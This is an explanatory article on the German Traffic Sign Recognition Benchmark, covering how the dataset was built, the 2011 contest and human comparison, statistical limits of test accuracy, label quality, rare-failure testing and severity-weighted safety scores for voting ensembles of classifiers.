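# The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark and the limits of accuracy as a measure of safety

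## The dataset and how classifiers are scored on it

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a public collection of 51,840 colour photographs of German road signs. Each photograph shows one sign, cropped from a larger image, and has one of 43 class labels, such as "speed limit 50", "stop" or "no overtaking". A group at the Institut für Neuroinformatik (INI) of Ruhr-Universität Bochum made the collection from video shot on German roads and released it in 2011 for a machine-learning contest. Contestants trained a program on about three quarters of the photographs and ran it on the rest. They were scored on test accuracy, the share of test photographs given the correct class, which counts every mistake equally. The winning program scored higher than the people who took the same test, and the best scores since then are a little above 99.7%. Researchers still use the set in 2026,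 often to study classifiers whose mistakes could cause harm.

To read a road sign from a moving car, software has to find the sign in the camera picture, decide which sign it is, and usually follow it from frame to frame. GTSRB tests only the second step, classification. Before it existed, outsiders could hardly compare sign classifiers. *Man vs. Computer*, the 2012 paper by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues that describes the full dataset, lists earlier classifiers with accuracies mostly between 92 and 97%, but their developers had tested them on different and mostly private data, with between 6 and 193 classes.

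### What a classifier takes in and gives out

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The input dimension is the total count of these numbers, or height times width times three, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels has an input dimension of 3,072. The GTSRB photographs come in many sizes and most classifiers accept only one, so researchers first rescale every image to a single size, which varies between studies. The winners of 2011 used 48 by 48 pixels (6,912 numbers), and some recent networks take 96 by 96 (27,648).

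A classifier turns those numbers into 43 scores, one per sign class. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on proving facts about the inner workings of networks, uses a GTSRB classifier small enough to describe step by step. Its first layer slides 16 filters, each three pixels by three, across the image. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its own weights and adds up the results, so the sum is high wherever a certain pattern, such as an edge, occurs. The network sets negative sums to zero, then averages each two-by-two block of values, which halves the height and width. Repeating these steps with 32 filters produces 32 maps of 8 by 8 values, or 2,048 numbers. Two further layers of weighted sums reduce these to 128 numbers and then to the 43 scores. The network has about 273,000 adjustable weights. Training adjusts them over many passes through the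 labelled photographs so that the correct class gets a higher score.

Most such classifiers end with a function called softmax, which turns the scores into something like probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With only three classes, scored 4, 2 and 1, the powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the classes get 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The class with the largest value is the classifier's answer, and that value is its confidence. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that answers with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time, so someone has to measure how often they are.

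The list of 43 classes has no entry for "none of these". Given a sign outside the list, or an advertising poster, the network still produces 43 confidences that add up to 100%, and one of them is still the largest. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so −96, −98 and −99 give the same confidences as 4, 2 and 1. An image that scores badly for every class can therefore still get a high confidence for one of them.

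Much of the safety research on GTSRB concerns small changes to the input. An adversarial perturbation is a change designed to make the classifier err. Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that reduces a list of changes to one number. Three norms are common. For example, if a toy image of four numbers, all equal to 100, becomes 103, 100, 96, 100, the changes are 3, 0, −4 and 0.

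- The L0 norm counts how many numbers changed at all, here 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here that is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5.
- The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest single change, here 4.

The choice of norm matters because each norm suits a different kind of tampering. A sticker changes few pixels but can change them completely, so its L0 norm is small and its L∞ norm can be large. A faint haze changes every pixel slightly, so its L0 norm is large and its L∞ norm is small. A robustness test sets a perturbation budget, the largest change it allows, which can be interpreted only if the norm is known.

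### From ten hours of video to 51,840 photographs

The Bochum group recorded about ten hours of daytime video while driving on different types of German road in March, October and November 2010. The camera took 25 frames a second at 1360 by 1024 pixels, with automatic exposure. Annotators marked the signs by hand, which gave 144,769 pictures of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes.

A car films a sign repeatedly as it approaches, and the pictures of one physical sign form a track. The raw tracks ranged from about 5 to about 250 pictures, depending mostly on the car's speed. Stallkamp and colleagues discarded every track with fewer than 30 pictures and every class with fewer than 9 tracks, then kept 30 pictures at equal intervals from each longer track that remained. They explain that without this cap, signs that drivers pass slowly, such as stop signs and low speed limits, would have filled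 the set with nearly identical pictures. They kept 30 pictures rather than one because a sign's appearance changes as the car approaches. The sign is small and coarse at a distance and prone to motion blur close up, and the light and background also change.

The rules removed 27 of the 70 classes and nearly 700 of the signs. Thirty pictures take 1.2 seconds at 25 frames a second, so signs that came into view late or went by fast would have tended to be excluded too. That left 43 classes and 1,728 physical signs, with 30 pictures of each sign. Speed limit signs make up about a third of the pictures. The signs range from 15 by 15 pixels to 222 by 193, and each crop includes a margin of about 10%, and at least 5 pixels, around the sign.

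The group split the pictures into training and test sets at random within each class, but kept each track, meaning all the pictures of one physical sign, in the same set. If they had split the pictures individually, almost every test picture would have had a nearly identical one in the training data, and a program could have scored well by remembering particular signs. They suspected that an earlier Spanish collection of about 36,000 pictures had this flaw. They also shuffled the test pictures so that contestants could not guess a class from neighbouring pictures of the same track.

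The official files hold 39,209 training and 12,630 test pictures, a total of 51,839, which is one fewer than the 2012 paper reports. The test set divides evenly into 421 tracks of 30 pictures, and the training set is one picture short of 1,307 such tracks, so one training track probably lacks a picture. A second training archive, of 26,640 pictures, also circulates. It appears to be the half of the full dataset that the organisers published first, before they added another quarter. Some researchers train on this smaller archive, so it is worth checking which archive each study used before comparing results.

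The organisers scored each entry using only a text file that gave one class number, from 0 to 42, for each test picture. A wrong answer given with 40% confidence counted the same as one given with 99.9%, and it did not matter which sign the program mistook for which. Stallkamp and colleagues justify the equal weights by saying that every sign is equally important however often it appears. But the formula weights every picture equally, so a class with ten times as many pictures counts ten times as much. The organisers also reported separate results for groups of similar signs, but people usually quote the single overall figure.

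### The contest of 2011

The contest had two rounds. More than 20 teams entered the first, which ran online in January 2011. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues acknowledge problems with this round in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. Entries were unlimited at first and the leaderboard updated immediately, so a few teams submitted many near-duplicates, apparently to adjust their settings to the test pictures. The organisers then capped entries at ten. Contestants could also, in principle, have labelled the test pictures by hand.

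The final therefore used new images. It took place on 2 August 2011 at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in San Jose, California. INI's rules, posted beforehand, allowed each team one entry and about 80 minutes of computing, while four talks took place in the same session. The table gives the results and the number of mistakes each percentage implies.

| Entrant | Method | Test accuracy | Mistakes in 12,630 (about) |
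|---|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | Committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best single person | Human | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average person | Human | 98.84% | 147 |
| Sermanet | Multi-scale convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| CAOR | Random forest | 96.14% | 488 |
| Organisers' baseline | Linear discriminant analysis | 95.68% | 546 |

A convolutional network works with sliding filters, like the small example above. The team from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, trained many of them and averaged their outputs. They used five versions of the training pictures, the original and four with different corrections of brightness and contrast, and they shifted, rotated and rescaled every picture slightly at random on each training pass. One network took about two hours to train, and all of them together took about 50. Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University discarded colour and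 used a network that passes the results of its early layers, as well as its last one, to the final decision, so that fine detail and overall shape both count.

The other two methods learned from a summary of each picture rather than from raw pixels. The organisers supplied this summary with the data, and it counts the directions in which edges run in each small patch of the picture. Team CAOR fed it to a random forest, 500 decision trees that each learn from a random part of the training data and then vote. The baseline used an old technique that needs little computation, drawing straight boundaries between classes, and still got more than 95% right. Much of the GTSRB task is therefore easy, and the contest was over the last few percent of accuracy.

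### How the people took the test

Any claim that a classifier beat humans depends on how the humans were tested. In the first round, 36 people classified 350 pictures each by clicking one of 43 buttons. The program moved on after every click and did not allow corrections, and some participants reported that a slip of the mouse or a double click had caused errors. The published table gives their accuracy as 99.81%, which must be a misprint, probably for 98.81%. The row stands below one of 98.97%, and people got only 97.39% of the speed limits right. Since speed limits make up a third of the pictures, overall accuracy could not have been much above 99.1%.

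For the final, the organisers ran two new experiments. In the first, 32 people each classified up to 400 randomly chosen test pictures, together covering the test set exactly once. Each picture appeared on screen in its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with stronger contrast. Their average accuracy was 98.84%, but the spread between individuals was hard to interpret because some will have been given harder pictures than others. In the second, one person classified all 12,630 pictures, over several sessions to limit fatigue. The organisers chose that person much as one chooses a classifier, by having eight candidates classify the same 500 pictures from outside the test set and selecting the best. That person's accuracy on the test set was 99.22%.

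The committee classified about 30 more pictures correctly than this person did. Stallkamp and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014) by McNemar's test, which uses only the pictures that one of them got right and the other got wrong. The test assumes that the pictures are independent, but pictures from the same track are not.

The conditions also favoured the programs. People saw isolated crops with almost none of the surrounding road, and the smallest signs were only 15 pixels across. On pictures larger than 45 pixels, the best person made no mistakes, while the programs got somewhat worse again on the largest ones. A driver who cannot read a sign at 20 pixels can read it a moment later at 60. The contest therefore showed that a program could beat people at sorting small, poor crops, which is a real achievement but a much narrower one than reading signs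 from a car.

### Scores since 2011

The top score on INI's official leaderboard, *Results*, is 99.71%, or about 37 mistakes. A group in Seville achieved it with a convolutional network containing three spatial transformers, which learn to shift, rotate and rescale the image before the filters process it. INI stopped accepting entries in April 2019 because few people still submitted them and the submission system took a lot of upkeep. The test labels have been public since August 2011, so researchers now score their own classifiers.

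*Optimizing AI-Based Traffic Sign Recognition in Electric Vehicles with GELU-Activated CNNs* (Yildiz, Meng and Swash, 2026) reports the best recent, clearly documented accuracy on the official test set. Yildiz and colleagues trained a network of about 11 million weights in three variants that differ only in the activation function, the rule a layer applies to each of its sums before passing it on. The common rule, which sets negative values to zero, gave 99.61%. A smoother rule called GELU gave 99.75%, or about 32 mistakes. The improvement, which they credit to the activation function, amounts to about 18 pictures, fewer than one track contains. They give one test figure per variant, with no spread over repeated training runs.

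Their paper also shows why it was useful to split the data by tracks. To monitor training, they set aside a random fifth of the training pictures, keeping the class proportions but, judging from their description, not keeping tracks together. The network was 99.99% accurate on those pictures but made many times more mistakes on the official test set, where every physical sign is new.

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher accuracy, 99.9%, for ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network trained and evaluated on GTSRB. This figure is hard to compare with the others. The paper describes the evaluation data as the official "train-validation" split, which may or may not mean the 12,630 test pictures. The researchers also tried three learning rates (the step size in training) and kept the one that scored best on that same data. Both points could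 inflate the result slightly. A good classifier trained on GTSRB now probably makes between 25 and 50 mistakes on the official test, which leaves little room for improvement.

Scores in that range depend on training pictures from the same source. Sielemann and colleagues also trained their network on computer-generated German signs alone, and it scored 98.3% on the real GTSRB pictures. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed every German picture from a worldwide collection of more than a million before training 19 models on it. Those models scored between 90.1 and 95.0% on GTSRB, all below the old linear baseline, which was trained on GTSRB itself.

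### Why safety researchers kept using it

Researchers who study classifier failures still use GTSRB, although benchmarks this close to their ceiling normally fall out of use. Part of the reason is practical. Anyone can download it, and a small network can classify most signs correctly from crops of 32 by 32 pixels. Methods that try to prove something about a network, or that search through many altered versions of each picture, take far more computing than plain classification, and small inputs and networks make them feasible. Images of handwritten digits are smaller still, and papers often use both. *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation*, for example, tests its attack on six datasets, including GTSRB, digits, satellite pictures and everyday objects.

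The other reason is what the labels mean. Anybody with a driving licence can judge how serious it is to mistake a speed limit of 20 for one of 120, whereas the seriousness of mistaking a handwritten 3 for an 8 depends on what the digit was for. Researchers can therefore grade mistakes on traffic signs as well as count them. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contains a table that assigns a severity level of 0, 1 or 2 to each of the 1,806 possible mix-ups between two GTSRB classes.

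One drawback of this convenience is that "tested on GTSRB" no longer describes a single test. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of classifier decisions, limits its networks to the ten most frequent of the 43 classes and gives higher accuracy as one reason. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses the smaller training archive and a random sample of 2,000 test images. Its smaller network, with 0.73 million weights, classifies 97.9% of those images correctly when they are unaltered. That is an error rate of about 2%, compared with roughly 0.25% for the best networks of the same year, so the classifiers in safety experiments are often not the ones with record scores.

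## What a test score of 99 percent can and cannot show

A classifier's accuracy on the 12,630 test photographs matters because it is used to estimate how often the classifier will misread signs that nobody has photographed yet. The estimate's reliability depends on how much independent evidence the photographs contain, how often researchers have consulted them while building the classifier, and whether the labels are right.

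### Sixty-eight mistakes

The committee of neural networks that won in 2011 scored 99.46%, which is about 68 mistakes. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), which describes the committee, also reports 68. It lists 12,569 test pictures, apparently the size of the first-round test set rather than the final one, but the error rate rounds to 0.54% with either total.

If each picture were an independent draw with the same chance p of a mistake, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured error rate and the true one, would be the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of pictures. With p = 0.0054 and n = 12,630, this is 0.00065, or 0.065 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured accuracy, so it would run from 99.33% to 99.59%. If someone repeated the test many times with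 new pictures, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

The result is less precise than it looks because the calculation requires 12,630 independent pictures, and the test set contains pictures of only 421 physical signs, each photographed 30 times within a few seconds.

### Thirty pictures of one sign

Stallkamp and colleagues report that a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the committee's mistakes, or at least 11 of the 68. The camera had overexposed about half of the pictures in that sign's track so badly that the yellow centre had mostly vanished, and those were the ones the committee got wrong. Without that sign, the committee would have scored about 99.55% or slightly more, so one sign in 421 moved the result by more than the supposed standard error.

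Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect. Let r be the correlation between mistakes on two pictures of the same sign, and m the number of pictures per sign. The variance of the number of mistakes on one sign is the sum of m variances, one for each picture, and m(m − 1) covariances, each r times as large as a variance. The total is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent pictures, and this factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of pictures by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pictures that would carry the same information.

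| Correlation r | Design effect (m = 30) | Effective sample | Standard error at 99.46%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,630 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 5,155 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 815 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 30 | 421 | 0.36 |

The organisers did not publish r for the committee, but the overexposed sign helps to estimate it. When mistakes are this rare, r is roughly the chance that a second picture of a sign is misclassified, given that the first one is. If the overexposed sign had 11 misclassified pictures and every other mistake was the only one on its sign, r would be about 0.05, which is close to the lowest plausible value. If instead all the mistakes came from signs with half their pictures misclassified, r would be about 0.48. The true value is probably between these, since the committee also misclassified a few pictures because of reflections and graffiti, which may not have lasted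 through a whole track.

At r = 0.5, the 68 mistakes carry only as much information as four or five independent ones, which is too few for the simple plus-or-minus formula to be reliable. Wilson's interval, which is more reliable when mistakes are rare, runs from about 98.7% to 99.8%. The average person's score (98.84%) and the best person's score (99.22%) both fall inside it.

Falling inside the interval doesn't settle whether the committee beat the best person, because both classified the same pictures and so faced the same hard signs. The published p-value of 0.014 accounts for this, but not for the correlation between pictures in the same track. If that correlation increased the variance by a factor of only 1.6, p would rise above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 30 pictures per sign, a correlation of 0.02 in the differences between the committee's and the person's results would be enough.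 The overexposed sign alone produces about that much, because the best person made no mistakes in its group of signs. The committee's win over the best person is therefore probably not statistically significant, although its leads over the average person and the other programs are much larger.

The contest's two rounds provide a rough check on this. In both, the organisers ran the same linear baseline, in three versions that used different variants of the edge summary, on test sets drawn at random from the same video. Stallkamp and colleagues reported first-round accuracies of 96.32, 94.51 and 94.73%. In the final, these fell to 95.68, 93.18 and 92.34%, although more training data was allowed, which should have helped. If the pictures were independent, the largest fall would be nearly eight standard errors, which practically never happens by chance. With r = 0.5, it is about two. Unless the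 organisers changed something else, the second set of 400-odd signs happened to be harder.

The test set may contain fewer than 421 independent examples. All the signs come from about ten hours of driving, and signs on the same road on the same day share their weather and light.

### Signs with only two examples

The problem is worse for rare signs. Each class has at least nine tracks, and about a quarter of them are in the test set, so the rarest classes have around two physical signs there, or 60 pictures. At r = 0.5, those 60 pictures give about as much information as four independent ones. If a classifier's true accuracy on such a class is 99%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the pictures were independent.

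Such a class also has little effect on the overall score. A classifier that misread all 60 of its pictures and made no other mistake would score 99.52%, slightly better than the winning committee.

The published percentages for "derestriction" signs, which end a speed limit or an overtaking ban, all fit a total of 360 pictures, which would be 12 physical signs spread over several classes. Misreading every picture of a single sign would therefore lower the score by 8.3 percentage points. The committee made one mistake (99.72%). Sermanet's network made 20 (94.44%), which could all have come from one sign.

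### What a perfect score would prove

If a classifier made no mistakes on the test, its measured error rate and the standard error from the formula above would both be zero, but its true failure rate could still be higher. If that rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with no observed failures. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

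For 12,630 pictures, the rule gives a bound of 0.024%, or one mistake in about 4,200. For 421 signs, it gives 0.71%, or one sign in 140. For a class with two test signs, the approximation breaks down and the exact formula gives 78%, so getting both right is very weak evidence that the next one will be right.

The Bochum group marked 2,416 signs in about ten hours of video, or about 240 an hour. A car that misread one sign in 140 on the same roads would make between one and two mistakes an hour. Even a perfect GTSRB score could not rule out that error rate at 95% confidence, and the best classifiers make about 30 mistakes on the benchmark. What counts as misreading a sign also depends on how the car combines successive views of it.

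The rule of three also applies to time and distance. Showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours of testing without it happening. At the Bochum rate, that is about 725,000 signs. For the most serious outcomes, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, a paper on testing self-driving cars, cite a US rate of 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles. To show that it does no worse, a car would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death. A sign classifier does not need a failure rate that low, because most misread signs hurt nobody, but 421 signs are still far too few to support any claim about rare failures.

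These bounds also assume that the signs were new to the developers as well as to the program.

### Fifteen years with the same test pictures

A developer who tries many versions of a classifier on the test set and reports the best one is partly reporting luck, because some versions happen to suit those particular pictures. Stallkamp and colleagues guarded against this in the competition final by using unseen pictures, but they published the labels three weeks later, and since then anyone has been able to use them as often as they like.

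The 99.71% at the top of the official leaderboard was measured on the same pictures used to select the network. In *Deep Neural Network for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, Arcos-García, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo (2017) compared 32 combinations of eight network designs and four optimisation methods. They tested each combination on the benchmark's 12,630 test pictures over 15 passes through the training data and recorded its highest accuracy. The best reached 99.49%. They then trained that design for longer, and it reached 99.71% on the 21st pass. They call the 12,630 pictures a validation set, the usual name for data that guides such choices, and they kept no other German pictures back for a final test.

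The bias is probably modest. Their paper gives an earlier network's accuracy as 99.11% plus or minus 0.10. If that range is the standard deviation between training runs, the best of 32 equally good classifiers would score about 0.2 percentage points, or some 26 pictures, above their average by luck. Choosing the best pass could add a little more. The network is surely very good, but it beat the previous record of 99.65% by about 8 pictures.

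Defenders of old benchmarks reasonably reply that everybody has tuned to the same pictures, so all the scores are somewhat inflated, and that fresh test sets for other image benchmarks have often lowered all the scores while leaving the order of the models mostly intact. The three linear baselines from the two GTSRB rounds partly support this. The best one stayed the best on new pictures, but the other two, which were 0.22 points apart in the first round, changed places.

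A stable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing which kind of classifier to build, provided the gaps are large. It would justify preferring convolutional networks to classifiers with linear boundaries, for example. It can't reliably separate classifiers that differ by only 8 or 18 pictures, and it doesn't give the true error rate, which an engineer needs to decide whether a classifier is good enough for a car. Two classifiers can keep their order while both fail twice as often on new signs.

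### Wrong labels and duplicates

The best classifiers make about 30 mistakes, so a handful of wrong labels would matter, because a correct answer counts as a mistake wherever the label is wrong. Other well-known datasets also contain wrong labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an error rate of 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs, and 12% in a sample of mostly wild animals. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a check of 200 labels from each of two datasets used to train object detectors. Reviewers judged 6 labels certainly wrong in COCO, a general collection, and 3 in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

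The share of wrong labels in GTSRB's test set must be well below the 1.5% found in the Cityscapes sample. At that rate, about 190 test pictures would be mislabelled, yet the best recent network's answers differ from the labels on only about 32. The rate is lower partly because the annotators labelled signs in the original camera images, where they could see the surroundings. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes wrong labels from missing ones, where a picture shows several objects and the label names only one. GTSRB largely avoids missing labels because each picture is cropped to a single sign.

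If an annotator chose the wrong class for a sign, the mistake would probably affect the sign's whole track. An accurate classifier would then be marked wrong on about 30 pictures, so if a network made only 32 mistakes, there can be at most one such sign. The best person in the 2011 experiment also agreed with every label for the blue mandatory signs and the signs with unique shapes, which is a partial check of the labels.

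This reasoning may not hold for systematic label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that wrong labels in common benchmarks are mostly of this kind. If annotators consistently confuse two classes, a network can learn the confusion from the training labels and score well by repeating it. This is much less likely with standardised road signs than with similar animal species, but nobody seems to have published a full audit of the GTSRB class labels.

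The known faults in the data are small. Stallkamp and colleagues attribute two of the committee's mistakes to badly placed boxes that left the sign off-centre. INI's *Dataset* page mentions early files in which the recorded image size was wrong by one pixel, which did not affect the classes. INI also corrected one class label and added six signs that annotators had missed in the training data of a sister benchmark for finding signs in whole camera pictures.

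Near-duplicates shared between training and test data can also inflate scores. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) found them in two collections of licence-plate pictures. In AOLP, 46.9% of the test pictures had a near-duplicate in the training set under one common split, and 67.6% under another. In CCPD, the larger collection, the share was 19.1%. The official GTSRB split avoids this problem because it divides the data by track and, according to INI, no physical sign has more than one track.

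### Looking for rare failures on purpose

Rare failures take many trials to find, so engineers sometimes use importance sampling, which makes the failures more common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose that random camera noise makes a classifier fail once in a million pictures. A tester can instead draw noise from a different distribution that makes the harmful patterns 10,000 times as likely, and count each failure as one ten-thousandth of a failure. If 1,000 trials then produce 10 failures, the estimate is 10 divided by 10,000 and again by 1,000, which is one in a million. Ordinary sampling would probably have found nothing in 1,000 trials, but importance sampling requires knowing which patterns are harmful, which is the hard part.

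Arief and colleagues tried this on MicronNet, a small network that scores 98.7% on GTSRB. They took one correctly classified picture from each class, at 32 by 32 pixels, and added random noise to every pixel. They trained a second, much smaller network to predict which inputs MicronNet would get wrong, then used an optimisation program to find the most likely noise patterns that it predicted would cause a mistake. Finally, they drew new noise around those patterns and weighted each failure as described above.

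They estimated about 2 mistakes per million noisy pictures. To bring the relative error down to 10%, their method needed about 419,000 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 18.2 million, about 43 times as many. With weaker noise, which makes failures rarer, they report that ordinary sampling would need 659 times as many samples as their method. That figure is less solid because they calculated the number of ordinary samples from a formula instead of running the sampling.

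The estimate of 2 per million also depends on an incomplete search for harmful patterns. The search ran for 72 hours, and the team stopped it at 100 patterns, although they say there are many more. If the missing patterns lead to different kinds of failure, the new noise will rarely produce them and the estimate will tend to be too low. The paper reports close agreement with ordinary sampling, but the ordinary run it describes found a single mistake in 100,000 samples, which is compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 56 per million. Two more cautious versions of the method, designed to give upper bounds, gave results roughly 10 and 14 times higher.

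The figure of 2 per million also applies only to 43 pictures that MicronNet had already classified correctly, under one kind of noise that changes every pixel independently. MicronNet misclassifies 1.3% of the ordinary test pictures, or 13,000 per million, with no added noise. Motion blur, glare and dirt change neighbouring pixels together, so estimating a failure rate for real driving would require a realistic model of how often each occurs and how severe it is.

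## Which mistakes are dangerous

Even an exact failure rate would not show how much harm the failures could do, because it counts confusing two warning triangles the same as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. Stallkamp and colleagues justified equal weights by saying that every sign is equally important. That is a good reason not to neglect rare signs, but two misreadings of the same sign can have very different consequences. A car that mistakes a stop sign for "no entry" will probably still stop, but it may not if it mistakes the sign for a speed limit.

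### Where the mistakes fall

A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each answer, so each cell counts how often signs of one class received a particular answer. In the matrices from the 2011 final, Stallkamp and colleagues found two clusters of errors, made by people and by every program except Sermanet's network. Speed limits were mostly confused with other speed limits, and triangular warning signs with other triangles, so the answer had the right outline but the wrong number or picture inside it. Typical examples are confusing the exclamation mark of the general danger sign with the traffic light, or the winding road with the leaping deer, which both put a diagonal black band in the middle of the triangle.

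Drivers should respond to most warning triangles in much the same way, by paying attention and perhaps slowing down, so confusing them often does no harm. Confusing two speed limits is one of the most common kinds of mistake and also one of the most dangerous, because the signs set different speeds.

| Accuracy by group (%) | Committee | Best person | Sermanet's network | Linear baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
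| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 98.61 | 95.37 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.87 | 96.80 |
| Derestriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 94.44 | 85.83 |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 100.00 | 97.18 | 97.18 |
| Danger (triangles) | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.03 | 93.73 |
| Unique shapes | 99.22 | 100.00 | 98.63 | 98.63 |

People and networks failed on different signs. Speed limits caused more than 70% of the best person's mistakes, especially in small pictures where the digits blur. They make up about a third of the test set, so the accuracy percentages imply that this person misread about 70 of them and the committee 22. The committee did worse on signs with unique shapes, such as the diamond that marks a priority road, which none of the people misread. Compared with the best person, it made nearly 50 fewer mistakes on speed limits but nearly 20 more on all other signs, so it led by about 30 in total.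 Overall accuracy therefore understates the committee's advantage for anyone who considers misread speed limits the worst mistakes, while someone more worried about stop and priority signs might prefer the person.

The linear baseline also tended to classify round signs of all kinds as speed limits. Stallkamp and colleagues attribute this to the large share of speed limits in the training data. A car relying on this classifier would sometimes adjust its speed to limits that did not exist.

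### From mistakes to a risk score

In *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2024) replaced the equal penalties with graded ones. They used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which people list the ways a system can fail and normally rate each failure on how probable it is, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to notice it before it does harm. Gao and colleagues left out the last rating because the system makes its predictions in real time. They listed eight failures, including a blocked camera, a late answer and a cyberattack, but scored only the misreading of a sign of one class as another.

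They rated every possible mix-up in a severity matrix, where level 0 means no danger, level 1 means a bad effect that is unlikely to cause an accident, and level 2 means a possible serious accident. Only 104 of the 1,806 mix-ups, about 6%, are at level 2, and in about three quarters of those a speed limit is either the true sign or the answer. They then turned the levels into penalties of 0, 1 and 10 points. If P(i, j) is the share of all test pictures that show class i and get the answer j, and S(i, j) is the penalty for that mix-up, then

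risk = sum of P(i, j) × S(i, j) over all mix-ups

safety score = 1 / (1 + risk)

The risk is the average penalty per picture, with 10 points for a severe mistake and 1 for a minor one. AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks tested, made 45 severe and 155 minor mistakes on 6,315 pictures. Its penalty was 45 × 10 + 155 × 1 = 605 points, or 0.0958 per picture, which gives a safety score of 1 / (1 + 0.0958) = 91.26%. Its accuracy of 94.17% implies about 368 mistakes, so about 168 of them carried no penalty.

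The score is easy to mistake for an accuracy. Only about 3% of the pictures led to a mistake above level 0, so a score of 91% does not mean that 91% of the readings were safe. The lowest possible score is 1/11, or about 9%, which a classifier would get if it made a severe mistake on every picture.

### When accuracy and safety disagree

Gao and colleagues wanted the score mainly to combine networks. An N-version system runs several different programs on the same input and merges their answers, in the hope that they will not all fail together. Their N-version system used AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, three well-known image classifiers, each trained separately on GTSRB. They used half of the official test set to decide how much each network's vote should count and the other half to test the combined system.

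In a majority vote, two networks that agree outvote the third. In a soft vote, the system adds up the three networks' confidences for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Gao and colleagues also tried multiplying each network's confidences by a weight before adding them. They set the weights in inverse proportion to the networks' risk scores, which gave 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. For comparison, they gave the confusion and severity matrices to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to propose weights. It proposed more even weights of 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419.

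| System | Accuracy (%) | Severe mistakes | Minor mistakes | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17 | 45 | 155 | 91.26 |
| VGG16 | 97.37 | 20 | 62 | 96.02 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13 | 17 | 27 | 96.98 |
| Majority vote | 97.88 | 17 | 56 | 96.69 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.32 | 14 | 47 | 97.12 |
| Soft vote, risk weights | 98.40 | 11 | 24 | 97.92 |
| Soft vote, GPT-4o weights | 98.50 | 13 | 42 | 97.35 |

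They also published an accuracy of 97.13% for a vote that applies the risk weights to the networks' final answers instead of their confidences. That figure cannot be right. EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight, so it wins every vote, and the result should equal its own accuracy of 98.13%.

Accuracy and safety rank the three single networks in the same order, but they disagree about the last two soft votes. GPT-4o's weights produced about six more correct answers than the risk weights, but also two more severe mistakes and 18 more minor ones. A difference of two pictures is very weak evidence, because a count of about 12 varies by three or four through chance alone. One awkward sign, which appears in 30 pictures, could easily produce that difference, and one or two signs could even account for the 18 minor mistakes.

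*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, the same researchers' 2025 extension of the study, repeats the comparison on a new random half of the test set. The GPT-4o weights were again more accurate, at 98.61% against 98.35%, and again led to more minor mistakes, 45 against 28. But both systems made 14 severe mistakes, so the earlier difference disappeared, even though the two runs were not independent. Both halves come from the same 12,630 pictures and must share many of them.

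The choice of 10 points for a severe mistake affects some comparisons. It does not change the order of the two weighted soft votes in the first run, because the risk weights led to fewer mistakes at both levels of severity. But the soft vote with equal weights made three fewer severe mistakes and 20 more minor ones than EfficientNetB0 alone, so it has the better safety score only if a severe mistake counts for more than about 6.7 minor ones. The researchers chose 10 points to penalize severe mistakes heavily, but nothing in the analysis determines that value.

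### The same networks under attack

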